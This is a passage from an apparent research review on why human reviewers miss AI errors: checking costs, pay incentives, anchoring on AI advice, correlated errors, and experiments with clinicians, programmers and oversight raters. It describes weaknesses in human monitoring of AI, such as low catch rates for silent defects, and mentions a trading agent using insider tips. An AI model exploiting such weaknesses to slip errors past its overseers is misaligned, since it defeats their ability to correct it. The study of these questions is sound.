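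Checking can also do harm. If a reviewer who checks every output needlessly rejects 1% of the correct ones, at a cost of 400 each, that adds 0.98 × 0.01 × 400, or about 3.9, to the cost of each check. The total is then almost 9, more than the 8 that the check was worth. Something like this may have happened in a fact-checking experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, cited in *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025), where giving the whole task to the AI worked better than combining it with people. Bainbridge also mentions a study in which computer help made performance worse, because the operators still made the decisions themselves and had to check the computer as well.

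People may still check too much or too little, because applying the condition requires knowing p and d, and their guesses may be far off. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, model a worker who divides limited time between doing each project carefully and doing more projects. If the worker judges the AI's ability correctly, a more capable AI always improves the total result, because the worker can safely take on more. A worker who overestimates the AI cuts effort too quickly, so over some range a better AI lowers total performance. Underestimating the AI only slows the gains. The paper is theoretical, and Skitka's students show that people can rate a machine below its true reliability and still stop watching the gauges.

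The person who checks may also bear little of the loss. If an error harms a patient or customer by 1,000 but harms the reviewer by only 100, through trouble and embarrassment, the check with a 40% chance of success is worth 0.8 to the reviewer but takes 5 in effort. A reviewer who knows all the probabilities exactly can therefore still check much less than everyone else would want.

### The price of paid vigilance

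An employer can try to close that gap by paying for accuracy. Bastani and Cachon (2025) argue that this becomes more expensive as the AI improves, and call the problem the human-AI contracting paradox. In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) treat Bastani and Cachon's result as a special case of a more general one.

In the general model, the AI is wrong with probability p, and a worker who makes an effort e corrects its error with probability q(e). The final output is then right with probability

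1 − p × (1 − q(e))

If the AI is wrong with probability p, a worker who submits its output unchecked is right with probability 1 − p. Effort can raise that by at most p, so when errors are rare, a bonus for correct outputs mostly rewards the worker for the AI's accuracy.

Suppose that checking an output takes effort the worker values at 50 cents, and that a check catches half of the errors. If the AI's error rate is p, a bonus of R dollars for each correct output makes checking worthwhile only if R × p × 0.5 is more than $0.50, so R has to exceed 1/p dollars. That is $10 if the AI is wrong 10% of the time, $100 at 1% and $1,000 at 0.1%. The employer also has to pay the bonus on nearly every output, since nearly all of them are correct.

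Yin and colleagues prove that required pay grows at least in proportion to 1/p under any scheme in which pay rises linearly with the number of correct outputs, including schemes that spot-check a random sample. For more elaborate rules that depend only on accuracy, they prove a slower minimum rate of growth, but the required pay still rises without limit as p approaches zero.

The result depends largely on the assumptions that the employer cannot observe effort and that pay cannot fall below zero. An employer who could see which tests a reviewer ran could pay the reviewer to run them. A heavy fine for each missed error would also restore the incentive to check without a huge bonus, and physicians who could lose their licences already face something similar. The result fits pieceworkers who label data much better than it fits professionals.

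In its summary of Bastani and Cachon's work, the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative says a rational manager might respond by delaying the better AI, choosing a less reliable one that keeps people engaged, or relying on the AI alone and accepting occasional failures. The Initiative also recommends AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others, so that people know where to look for errors. The checking condition shows why this would help. If all the errors in the earlier example fell within a known tenth of the outputs, the error rate in that tenth would be 20%, and a check there would be worth 80 and cost 5.

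Yin and colleagues propose planting errors in a small share of tasks instead, and paying workers a bonus for each one they correct. If 5% of tasks contain a planted error, the worker in the example needs a bonus of just over $20 for each correction. The worker corrects half of the planted errors, so the employer pays about 50 cents per task on average, however reliable the AI is. The method works only if workers cannot tell planted errors from real ones, because if the planted errors are cruder, workers will learn to catch crude errors.

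Bainbridge warned against artificially raising the rate of computer failures, because operators would stop trusting the system. The objection is serious in a control room, where people must act immediately on what the system shows them. It is weaker for a queue of documents, where the employer announces in advance that errors will be planted and can remove them all before anyone uses the work.

### What extra effort should achieve

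One objection to this view is that people who do check still miss errors. In the experiments by Wen and colleagues, readers used all of their three minutes, and programmers spent slightly longer and ran slightly more tests on the programs the model wrote after its extra training. Both groups still accepted more wrong answers after that training than before it. A defender of the attention view could reply that they looked in the wrong places or didn't think hard enough, but if every missed error is proof of too little effort, no experiment could count against the view. Researchers therefore have to measure effort separately from success, for instance by the time people spend, the sources they open or the tests they run.

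The attention view predicts that anything that gets people to look harder, such as a larger bonus, more time or fewer competing tasks, should raise the catch rate even when the AI output and the available evidence stay the same. The other two explanations do not predict this. If the failure is hidden, the extra effort goes into checks that cannot expose it. If the AI's answer has already shaped how a person reads the case, thinking longer may only give them more reasons to agree.

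The study of pilots by Mosier and colleagues gives this prediction mixed support. Holding some pilots accountable for their performance did not significantly change it. But pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, whichever group they were in. That fits the attention view, although pilots with a strong sense of responsibility may also have been better pilots.

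## The view that AI advice draws people into the same errors

A third explanation for missed errors is that people who already know the AI's answer judge the case differently, however carefully they look.

In the billing example, suppose the programmer first reads the agent's note that it added up the charges that still stand. The line that skips refunds then looks like a sensible way to keep only those charges. Without the note, the programmer might have stopped to ask what a refund should do to a member's total. The programmer may read the line just as carefully in both cases.

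*Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021), a study of physicians reading chest X-rays, suggests how AI advice could draw people into the same errors. A proposed diagnosis may act as an anchor, a starting point that people don't move far enough away from, and may lead them to look for features that fit it. Physicians typically ask a colleague for advice after looking at the case themselves, while software may show its answer before they start.

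Moving towards the AI's answer is sometimes the right choice. Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time on a yes-or-no question, a reviewer working alone is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the AI's accuracy gives odds of 9 to 1 for its answer, and the reviewer's accuracy gives odds of 4 to 1 against it. Combined, the odds are 9 to 4 in the AI's favour, so the reviewer should defer. A reviewer who is equally sure of every case should defer every time, and will then never correct the AI, even with perfect attention and logic. To catch an error, this reviewer needs some cases where their own evidence against the AI's answer is stronger than 9 to 1.

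### Why two checkers can be little better than one

Adding a human check to an AI system works only to the extent that the person and the AI make different mistakes. Suppose a laboratory worker misses 20% of hazards and an AI misses 40%. The share that both miss is

P(both miss) = P(person misses) × P(AI misses) + C

where C is the covariance of their errors, a measure of how much more often they fail together than chance would predict.

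| How the errors are related | C | Hazards both miss |
|---|---|---|
| They never coincide | −0.08 | 0% |
| They are independent | 0 | 8% |
| They overlap fully | 0.12 | 20% |

When their errors overlap fully, the AI misses everything the worker misses, so it adds nothing to what the worker would have found alone. Errors can overlap even if the worker and the AI never communicate, because some hazards are hard for both to spot.

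Published reliability estimates often assume that the person and the AI make errors independently. Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, argues that an imperfect AI can still make a laboratory much safer as a second check. If a person finds 80% of hazards and an AI finds 60%, Radpour calculates that together they miss 8%, a gain of 12 percentage points over the person alone. If a tired worker finds only 50% and the AI finds 70%, they miss 15%, a gain of 35 points. These figures multiply the two miss rates, which assumes that C is zero. If the misses overlapped fully, the first gain would vanish and the second would shrink to 20 points.

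Radpour acknowledges that the danger is greatest when people defer uncritically and their errors become correlated with the AI's, but expects the errors of an AI that advises or audits to remain largely uncorrelated with human lapses, since software doesn't get tired or develop tunnel vision. This is a reasonable argument about why the two fail when they work separately, but it doesn't show that their errors stay uncorrelated once the person has seen the AI's answer.

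Deference can even push the joint failure rate above 20%, because it can make people miss hazards that they would have caught alone. Suppose the worker deals with every hazard the AI flags. The only ones that can escape are the 40% that the AI misses, and the share that does escape is

0.40 × (1 − q)

where q is the share of the AI's misses that the worker still catches. If the two err independently, q is 80% and 8% of hazards escape. If the AI's clean report reassures the worker enough to lower q to 40%, then 24% escape, and the laboratory was safer without the AI. The break-even point is a q of 50%.

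People may also give too much weight to agreement. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a person who treats their own evidence and the AI's as independent when the two overlap, a mistake known as correlation neglect. Suppose a scan is as likely to be clear as not, and a reviewer and an AI, each right 80% of the time, both judge it to be clear. If their errors are independent, the odds that it is clear are 4 × 4 to 1, or 94%. If they always make the same errors, the probability stays at 80%. A reviewer who reads the AI's answer first and then agrees with it may feel 94% sure when the evidence supports much less confidence.

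### Nurses with misleading predictions

Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods, the last of whom had earlier studied automation surprises in cockpits, tested how nurses respond when an AI's predictions are good, mediocre or poor. They describe the experiment in *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025), an essay for the online magazine AI Frontiers. Each of 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses reviewed ten historical cases from intensive care and rated their concern for each patient from 0 to 10. They always had a chart of the patient's vital signs, laboratory results and demographic details. Beyond that, there were four versions of the display:

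- no help from the AI;
- a percentage predicting how likely the patient was to need emergency care;
- annotations marking the data relevant to the patient's condition;
- both the percentage and the annotations.

Neither the nurses nor the algorithm did better on every case. The algorithm struggled with some cases that nurses handled easily without help, so the two should have complemented each other. Compared with working without AI, participants performed 53% to 67% better when the AI's predictions were most accurate and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading.

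The percentages compare the change in people's concern with the gap between their ratings of emergency and non-emergency patients without AI, so a decline can exceed 100%. Suppose, with invented numbers, that nurses without AI give emergency patients an average of 7 and other patients a 4, a gap of 3 points. A 60% improvement would raise an emergency patient's score by 1.8 points, to 8.8. A 100% decline would lower it by 3 points, to 4, the same as the average for non-emergency patients. A 120% decline would lower it to 3.4, below that average. These percentages are not error rates and don't show how many patients would have gone without care.

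The figures also describe the extremes. The average effect in a hospital would depend on how often the predictions were badly wrong.

Annotations did little to protect people from a misleading prediction, even when the marked data didn't support it. In Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), Rayo says that the prediction, shown as a solid red bar, overwhelmed any effect the annotations had. It is hard to blame this on hidden failures, since the evidence against the prediction was on the screen and sometimes marked.

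It is less clear that the experiment rules out inattention, as Morey, Rayo and Woods say it does. Their follow-on analyses suggest that participants did not reliably recognise when a prediction was right or wrong. They conclude that the AI changed how people thought about patients, rather than making them try less or consciously hand over the decision. But a participant who glanced at the red bar and moved on wouldn't have recognised a wrong prediction either. A record of where participants looked, and for how long, would be stronger evidence. Also, most participants were undergraduates with varying amounts of clinical training, who had good reason to doubt their own reading of a chart.

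More experienced people are better at resisting wrong AI advice, but only up to a point. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale of how suspicious a scan looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI product but the researchers had made up. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

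| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The gap between the columns overstates the harm from wrong suggestions because it also includes the accuracy radiologists gained from right ones. Separating the two effects would require a comparison with radiologists who had no suggestions.

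### Fewer corrections when people have help

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, measured how much human and AI errors overlapped, with and without assistance. They were looking for complementarity, where a person and an AI together outperform either one alone. Their 3,957 items came from eight datasets and resembled AI oversight tasks. For instance, raters judged whether an AI assistant's message was deceptive, or whether a household robot should refuse an unsafe request. Other items tested factual knowledge and reasoning.

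The study recruited 416 people online, who made 35,613 judgements, three for each item in each of three conditions. The most common answer among the three raters counted as the committee's answer. In one condition, raters worked alone. The other two used different kinds of help:

- **Candidate answers.** Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced up to three possible answers, each with a short rationale. Raters saw them in random order, without the model's ranking or confidence, and chose one. The hope was that seeing alternatives would help people notice when the model's favourite was wrong.
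- **Subtasks.** Gemini 3 Flash broke the question into smaller ones. It filled in the answers it was confident about, which raters could edit, and left the rest for them. It then combined the answers into a result for the rater to review, or divided the unresolved parts further.

Shi and colleagues define two quantities:

opportunity = P(committee right and model wrong)

risk = P(committee wrong and model right)

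The opportunity is the share of items on which people could correct the model's wrong answer, and the risk is the share on which using their answer would replace the model's right answer with a wrong one. A perfect referee, who picked the right answer whenever either people or the model had it, would reach the model's accuracy plus the opportunity. The referee would beat the more accurate of the two by the smaller of the opportunity and the risk.

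Without help, committees were right on 62.5% of items and Sonnet on 65.3%. Only the committee was right on 12.7% of items (the opportunity), and only Sonnet was right on 15.5% (the risk). Someone who always picked the right answer when either had it would therefore have been right on 78.0%. Human and model errors were far from independent, since both were wrong on the remaining 22% of items, and independent errors would have coincided on only 13% (0.375 × 0.347).

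Help from the AI hardly changed the committees' overall accuracy, but it made a large difference to which items they got right.

| Items | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate answers: all items | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| Candidate answers: where Sonnet was wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Subtasks: all items | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| Subtasks: where Gemini was wrong | 36.2% | 21.8% |

Committee accuracy rose by 7.3 points with candidate answers and 11.5 with subtasks where the model was right, which offset the losses where it was wrong. Of the roughly 1,370 items Sonnet got wrong, committees without help answered about 500 correctly, and committees with candidate answers about 280. The highest accuracy a perfect referee could achieve therefore fell from 78% to about 72%. On detailed plans for unsafe robot tasks, accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with candidate answers and to 84.9% with subtasks.

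Showing alternatives did not help as hoped. When the model's top candidate was wrong but another on the list was right, only 11% of raters who chose from the list picked the right answer in the deception dataset, and 16% did in a dataset about which of two chatbot replies a user preferred. Raters couldn't see which candidate the model ranked first, so they were not simply deferring to its ranking. The model's rationale may have persuaded them, or the wrong answer may have been the one most people would find plausible anyway.

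The subtask method often left people with little to do. In the cultural knowledge dataset, Gemini answered 96% of the subtasks, so raters mostly reviewed its work.

Individual cases suggest that people can reach the same error in several ways. In one case, a trading agent bought shares after insider tips and mentioned the tips in its report to a manager. The reference answer was that the report wasn't deceptive, and all three raters who worked alone agreed. All three raters who were given candidate answers called it deceptive, as Sonnet did, but they were less confident than those who worked alone, so they seem to have accepted the answer despite doubting it.

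In another case, raters had to choose the better of two replies to a writer worried about streaming. Gemini split the comparison into smaller questions and answered them in favour of the wrong reply. The three raters with this help took 57 to 347 seconds, against 27 to 80 seconds for those without it, and all chose the wrong reply. The third explanation predicts cases like this, where raters spend more time and still make the model's mistake. However, the "right" reply was only the one the original user had preferred, and raters did not see the earlier conversation.

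On a question about a Danish film director, Gemini's final answer was correct, but the raters saw only its subtasks, some with answers filled in. Each rater built on a different one of these, and they named three different wrong directors. Here the help caused errors without passing on the model's conclusion. Shi and colleagues chose this case and the one about the writer from a ranking of the largest effects, so the cases show that such errors can happen, but not how often.

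The study's comparisons are observational, because the researchers ran the conditions as separate studies and their records don't establish that they assigned people at random. So the raters who had AI help may have been less able or less careful to begin with. But then they should also have done worse on items the model got right, and they did better on those. Following the AI's advice explains that pattern more easily than a difference between the groups.

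Shi and colleagues sorted items by whether the model had been wrong in a separate run, not by whether the advice raters saw was wrong. Some raters may therefore have had good advice on an item that counted as a model error, or bad advice on one that counted as correct. On two datasets, the models could search the web in the scored run but not when assisting raters. One of these was a set of factual questions, where candidate answers lowered committee accuracy by 26.3 points. That loss may be due more to the assistant's lack of web search than to any general effect of advice. Each kind of help also came from a different model, so the study can't separate the effect of the method from that of the model.

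### How strong the pull is

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, found a much weaker effect across ten datasets covering over 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and predicting rearrests. Berger and colleagues compared people working alone, people with AI advice, and a hybrid in which a person and an AI judged each case separately. If the two agreed, their answer stood. If not, a second person who had not seen the AI's answer broke the tie.

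When the AI was wrong, the hybrid was 17.2 points less accurate than people alone and 11.9 points less accurate than people with advice, so wrong advice lowered people's accuracy by about 5 points. By the same subtraction, correct advice raised it by between 5 and 6 points. The AI was right 77% of the time, so advice helped on average. Wrong advice did pull people towards the AI's errors, but the drop in accuracy was far smaller than the roughly 15 points in Shi and colleagues' data. The advice here came without explanations, while Shi and colleagues' raters saw rationales or worked-out steps, which may be more persuasive.

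People who had reached their own answer before seeing the AI's advice often kept that answer. They kept a correct answer in 80% of cases when the AI's advice was wrong, but switched from a wrong answer to correct advice in only 34%. On these figures, rejecting good advice is a bigger problem than accepting bad advice.

Nobody in the hybrid saw the AI's answer, yet more AI errors got through than with ordinary advice. If the first person happened to make the same mistake as the AI, nobody checked the case again. When that person disagreed with a wrong AI answer, the tiebreaker, who had seen neither answer, chose correctly only 47% of the time. People and AI systems evidently find some of the same cases hard, so matching wrong answers don't prove that one influenced the other. The evidence for influence is the change in overlap when people see the advice, which is why Shi and colleagues' figures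 for people without help matter so much. The hybrid was still more accurate overall than ordinary advice in all ten datasets, because it made better use of the AI's correct answers, which were much more common than its errors.

People can also miss an AI's errors without adopting them. *EduPanel* (2026) tested experts who rated teaching videos and checked an AI system's ratings, some of which contained planted errors. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct outputs. They seldom changed their own ratings, revising 21% where the AI had a planted error and 17% where it was correct. A low catch rate is therefore not enough to show that AI advice has changed people's own judgement of a case.

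### Wrong advice from an AI and from anyone else

Even when wrong advice does harm, the cause may have nothing to do with AI. This question arose about a randomised trial that Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 and reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The 44 physicians in the trial had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, with conventional references and optional recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians had the model's unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

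Three physicians who didn't know which group a participant was in scored the answers on the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. Participating physicians given unaltered recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those given the flawed set averaged 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14.0 points. The leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points.

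These averages cover all six cases, although only three contained errors. If the groups did equally well on the other three, the score on the faulty cases fell by about 28 points. Looking at the recommendations was optional, and about 70% of participants in each group did so, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research.

Qazi and colleagues call the harm automation bias. In a reply, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argue that it resembles the harm from any wrong information. A misleading referral letter or a mistaken colleague might have lowered the scores just as much, and the trial had no group that tested this. It also had no group without recommendations. The comparison group had correct answers available for all six cases, so part of the difference may come from help that the physicians given wrong answers didn't get.

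Gaube and colleagues had already run one of the missing comparisons. They gave 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine eight chest X-rays, each with a suggested diagnosis. Human experts wrote all of the advice, but the researchers told some physicians that it came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. Each physician received wrong advice in two cases.

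Wrong advice made diagnoses much less accurate in both groups of physicians. Among the radiologists, 28% gave a wrong diagnosis both times they had wrong advice, and another 28% gave the right one both times. In the other group, 42% were wrong both times and 17% were right both times. The radiologists rated the advice as poorer when they thought it came from an AI, but labeling it as AI advice didn't significantly change accuracy in either group. Physicians were less confident in their wrong diagnoses, so some may have sensed a problem without acting on it.

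The experiment supports Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, but it tested only the effect of the label. People wrote the advice, and every participant saw the same wording, so the experiment can't show whether a language model's fluent reasoning is more persuasive than a colleague's short note. The label can also matter. In a follow-up that used only correct advice, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, physicians were more accurate when they believed the advice came from an AI. If the AI label makes people more willing to follow good advice, it might do the same for bad advice.

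To settle the dispute, researchers would need to assign physicians at random to diagnose the same cases under at least four conditions:

- no advice;
- a wrong answer from a language model, with its usual explanation;
- the same text, attributed to a colleague;
- the same wrong answer as a colleague would normally write it.

Comparison with the group without advice would show how much harm wrong advice does. Any difference between the two identical texts would come from believing that the source is an AI, and any difference between the two texts attributed to a colleague would come from the way language models write. If all three kinds of wrong advice did equal harm, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu would be right. Such a trial would need many more than 44 physicians, because the effects of two kinds of wrong advice probably differ much less than the effects of right and wrong advice.

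Even if that is right, language models could do more damage in total, because they can offer an opinion on every patient, while a physician may ask a colleague about one difficult case a week.

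## Whether people miss silent failures for lack of a signal or lack of effort

If a system hides its failures, people who check a faulty result should usually find nothing wrong, whereas people who have stopped checking should usually accept it without looking. The experiment behind the billing example recorded what programmers did before they approved faulty code, so it can show which happened more often.

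### Six tasks with a coding agent

Dissanayake and colleagues had 36 people each complete two rounds of three short Python tasks. In every round the agent wrote one correct function, one with a silent defect and one that failed visibly, in an order that varied between participants. Participants could edit the code, run it on their own inputs, question the agent and reopen the full list of requirements. They could hand over a function only after it passed the supplied checks. The researchers told participants in the instructions that these checks covered basic functionality, so participants knew that a pass did not prove the code correct.

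One silent-defect task left no usable record. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of the other 71, a catch rate of 39%. Dissanayake and colleagues write that participants readily identified the visible failures, but they do not give a catch rate for them. That rate would mean little anyway, because participants could not move on until the checks passed.

Catching a silent defect depended on choosing the right test. In the billing task, a test with a $40 charge and a cancelled $25 charge would miss the defect, because the faulty function handles cancellations properly and returns the correct total of $40. A test with a $40 charge and a $40 refund would reveal it, because the function still returns $40 when the correct total is zero. Both tests take seconds to write and follow from the requirements, but nothing on the screen shows which one will reveal the defect. The other tasks worked the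 same way.

| Task | Silent defect | Input that exposes it | Caught | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | Ignores refunds | A charge and an equal refund | 9 of 12 | 6.1 min |
| Tags | Treats "HIIT" and "hiit" as different tags when sorting | The same tag in both spellings | 6 of 12 | 10.1 min |
| Waitlist | Keeps a member's first listed request instead of the earliest | An earlier request further down the list | 5 of 11 | 6.4 min |
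| Equipment | Keeps a machine's first listed reading instead of the latest | Two readings for one machine, out of order | 4 of 12 | 7.9 min |
| Attendance | Drops a member from every class after the first | One member in two classes | 3 of 12 | 7.3 min |
| Conflicts | Merges classes that run back to back | One class that starts as another ends | 1 of 12 | 8.7 min |

The catch rate ranged from 8% to 75%, so the average of 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers planted. The average would have been 32% without the billing task and 46% without the conflicts task.

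### What participants did before they missed a defect

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did some checking beyond the compulsory checks. In 40, they examined a risk that the requirements raised, and in 35 of those they produced evidence that could reveal the defect. They recognised the defect in 30 cases and fixed it in 26 of them. They fixed it in two more cases without a targeted test, at least once by reading the code, and left it unfixed in the other 43.

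| Where the check stopped | Misses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Ran only the compulsory checks | 6 | 14% |
| Checked in general terms | 23 | 53% |
| Tested a relevant requirement, but not the faulty one | 5 | 12% |
| Produced revealing evidence and misread it | 5 | 12% |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 | 9% |

Only the six cases in the top row fit the simple claim that people stop checking. In the 23 general checks, participants reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own code without naming anything to look for. Someone who wanted to be finished might do that, and one participant told the researchers that the tasks "felt low stakes" and didn't seem to deserve more effort. But someone willing to do more who had no idea where the fault might be could do the same, so the record of actions can't distinguish lack of effort from lack of a signal.

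The five misread results are a problem for both views, because these participants had made the effort and had the evidence. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* uses the term "looking-but-not-seeing" for the same failure in earlier experiments, where people followed wrong automated advice after opening information that was enough to show it was wrong.

### Time, confidence and skill

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the silent-defect tasks where they recognised the fault and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Part of this difference arises because someone who finds a defect then has to repair it and test the repair, so the difference supports the attention view less strongly than it first appears to.

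The differences between tasks are also evidence against a simple link between effort and catching defects. Participants caught nine defects in the billing task and one in the conflicts task, even though they spent longer on the conflicts task. More time doesn't help much if nobody thinks to test two classes that share a boundary.

How participants spent the time is a better clue. They spent 62% of it not typing in the tasks they got right, compared with 43% in the tasks they got wrong. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that they may have been reading the code or thinking about unusual cases, though the keyboard record can't confirm this.

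Participants' confidence gave them almost no warning of a miss. In 34 of the 43 misses (79%), they rated their confidence that the function met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, averaging 4.14 after a catch and 3.49 after a miss. Of the sixteen people who caught one silent defect and missed the other, ten gave a higher thoroughness rating for the one they caught. People seem to have had some idea of how thoroughly they had checked, but not of whether they had checked enough. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) similarly found that a redesigned display of an agent's work helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy.

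Knowledge mattered too. Beginners in Python fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Frequent use of AI agents made no detectable difference. An experienced programmer who sees "keep the first reading" may wonder about duplicates that arrive out of order, so the line itself can be a signal of a defect to them but not to a beginner.

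### After feedback and after a visible failure

Between the two rounds, the researchers showed participants how their first three functions had performed. The catch rate then rose from 27.8% (10 of 36) to 51.4% (18 of 35). Participants went beyond the compulsory checks about as often as before, in about 92% of cases in the first round and 91% in the second. The share of cases in which they had revealing evidence rose from 42% to 57%, although this rise was not statistically significant. When they had such evidence, they recognised the defect in 11 of 15 cases in the first round and 19 of 20 in the second.

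The silent defects were no more visible in the second round, so the lack of a signal on the screen cannot fully explain why participants missed them in the first. One participant said the results had suggested "there might be a trap in the questions". In the odds formula, the feedback raised the odds participants gave to an error before any test. This is not clean evidence that feedback helped, because participants had also practised on three tasks and no group did both rounds without seeing results.

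Dissanayake and colleagues also tested whether a visible failure makes people more careful with the next task. They had first interviewed 12 regular AI users, one of whom said that finding an invented citation "snapped me out of it". In the experiment, participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came straight after a visible failure. When a task the AI had done correctly came in between, they caught 1 of 11 (9%). One success could plausibly be enough to restore trust, and the theory of complacency predicts something similar.

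The evidence for it is thin, however. The 24 cases come from 12 people and the 11 cases from six, and the difference barely reached significance (p = 0.046). Dissanayake and colleagues also report that participants caught 40% of the 35 silent defects that followed a visible failure, which is 14, but the catches listed for the two groups, 12 and 1, add up to 13. If the missing catch belongs to the smaller group, its rate is 2 of 11 and the difference is no longer significant (p is about 0.14 by Fisher's exact test).

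Overall, participants caught silent defects about as often after a visible failure (40%) as before one (39%). This comparison is also weak, because each participant had the same order of conditions in both rounds. People who met the silent defect before the visible failure in the second round had therefore already seen a visible failure in the first. The results are compatible with either a brief rise in vigilance or no rise.

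### Three differences between the visible and silent defects

The visible failures in this experiment differed from the silent ones in three ways, so the presence of a signal may not by itself explain why people caught the visible failures and missed the silent ones.

- **The signal named the problem.** A comment came with the failed checks and exposed the issue, so participants learned what was wrong as well as that something was. In the terms used earlier, they could skip the steps of suspecting, looking and obtaining evidence.
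- **Participants had to act on it.** They could submit a silent defect at any time, but could not continue with a visible one. A person who didn't care about the result would still have fixed it.
- **The defects were cruder.** The visibly faulty functions returned nothing, an empty list or the unchanged input. Anyone who ran the supplied example would probably have noticed, even without a failed check.

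Testing AI agents instead of people avoids the problem of human boredom, though not the other two. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), agents used outside tools that sometimes failed. They treated explicit error messages as a problem in 91.3% of trials and plausible wrong values in 58.8%. The rates were nearly identical for the three kinds of explicit error (a timeout, a missing tool and a renamed parameter), although each required a different response. The agents also reported a problem in 26.8% of the trials where the tool had worked, so some of their apparent catches were probably false alarms that happened to coincide with real failures. The gap between explicit errors and wrong values suggests that a visible sign can matter a great deal even without human complacency, but it doesn't show how much of the similar gap in people has the same cause.

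### When finding errors is the whole task

Another way to separate signal from effort is to study people whose only task was to judge AI output. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) had 86 Python programmers each assess ten AI-written assertions, which are lines of code that state what must be true of a function's output and raise an error if it isn't. One function returned the elements that two lists have in common, without repeats. For the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the right answer is [1], but the faulty assertion required [1, 1] and so would have rejected correct output.

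The programmers correctly judged 74% of the correct assertions and 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both. Catching 49% of the errors and needlessly rejecting 26% of the correct assertions gives a d′ of roughly 0.6 and a c of roughly 0.3 in signal detection theory. The two reviewers in the earlier invented example had a d′ of about 2. These programmers leaned slightly towards acceptance, but their main difficulty was telling correct assertions from incorrect ones.

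The participants had no other work to do, and half of the assertions were wrong, so they can't have become careless because errors were rare. This is good evidence that people miss silent errors even when checking is their only task. Some online participants may still have rushed, although the researchers included attention checks and kept the survey short after people in a pilot lost focus.

An experiment on code review suggests that people can miss silent failures for lack of effort rather than lack of a signal. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) asked 150 participants, most of them professional developers, to review a code change with two security flaws: sensitive information in an error message and a weak encryption algorithm. All participants were told to assume that the code compiled and passed every test, so the failures were silent. Some received no further instructions,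 while others were told that the researchers were interested in security. Those told about the interest in security were about eight times as likely to detect the flaws, although they reviewed the same code and had no sign that it contained any.

Once the developers knew what kind of problem to look for, a security checklist brought no significant further improvement, even when the researchers tailored it to the flaws in that change. In an earlier experiment by Braz and other colleagues, many developers who had missed a flaw found it after learning that one was there.

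People needed different things to succeed in the two experiments. A developer who knows that passwords need strong encryption will recognise a weak algorithm on sight if they are thinking about security. A programmer has to work through the logic of an assertion to see that it mishandles repeated values, and being told to judge it is not enough. The security instruction was also more than a request for effort, because it narrowed the search to one class of error. A request to "review carefully" might have helped much less.

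### Physicians with evidence against the AI

The experiments with programmers measured what people found in a single piece of work, whereas *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether physicians notice an AI's mistake as results come in. The physicians treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. For each patient, the physician chose whether to give the drug and then saw whether the patient recovered. The classification was meaningless because the drug worked equally well in both groups.

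In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, with 118 physicians, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. Afterwards, physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

| | "Highly sensitive" patients | "Less sensitive" patients | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: gave the drug | 89% | 56% | |
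| Experiment 1: rated effectiveness | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Experiment 2: gave the drug | 78% | 37% | |
| Experiment 2: rated effectiveness | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

The physicians followed the labels and still believed them at the end. In the first experiment, this harmed the patients labeled less sensitive. The average physician left about 13 of them untreated. About nine of those 13 would have recovered with the drug, compared with two or three without it.

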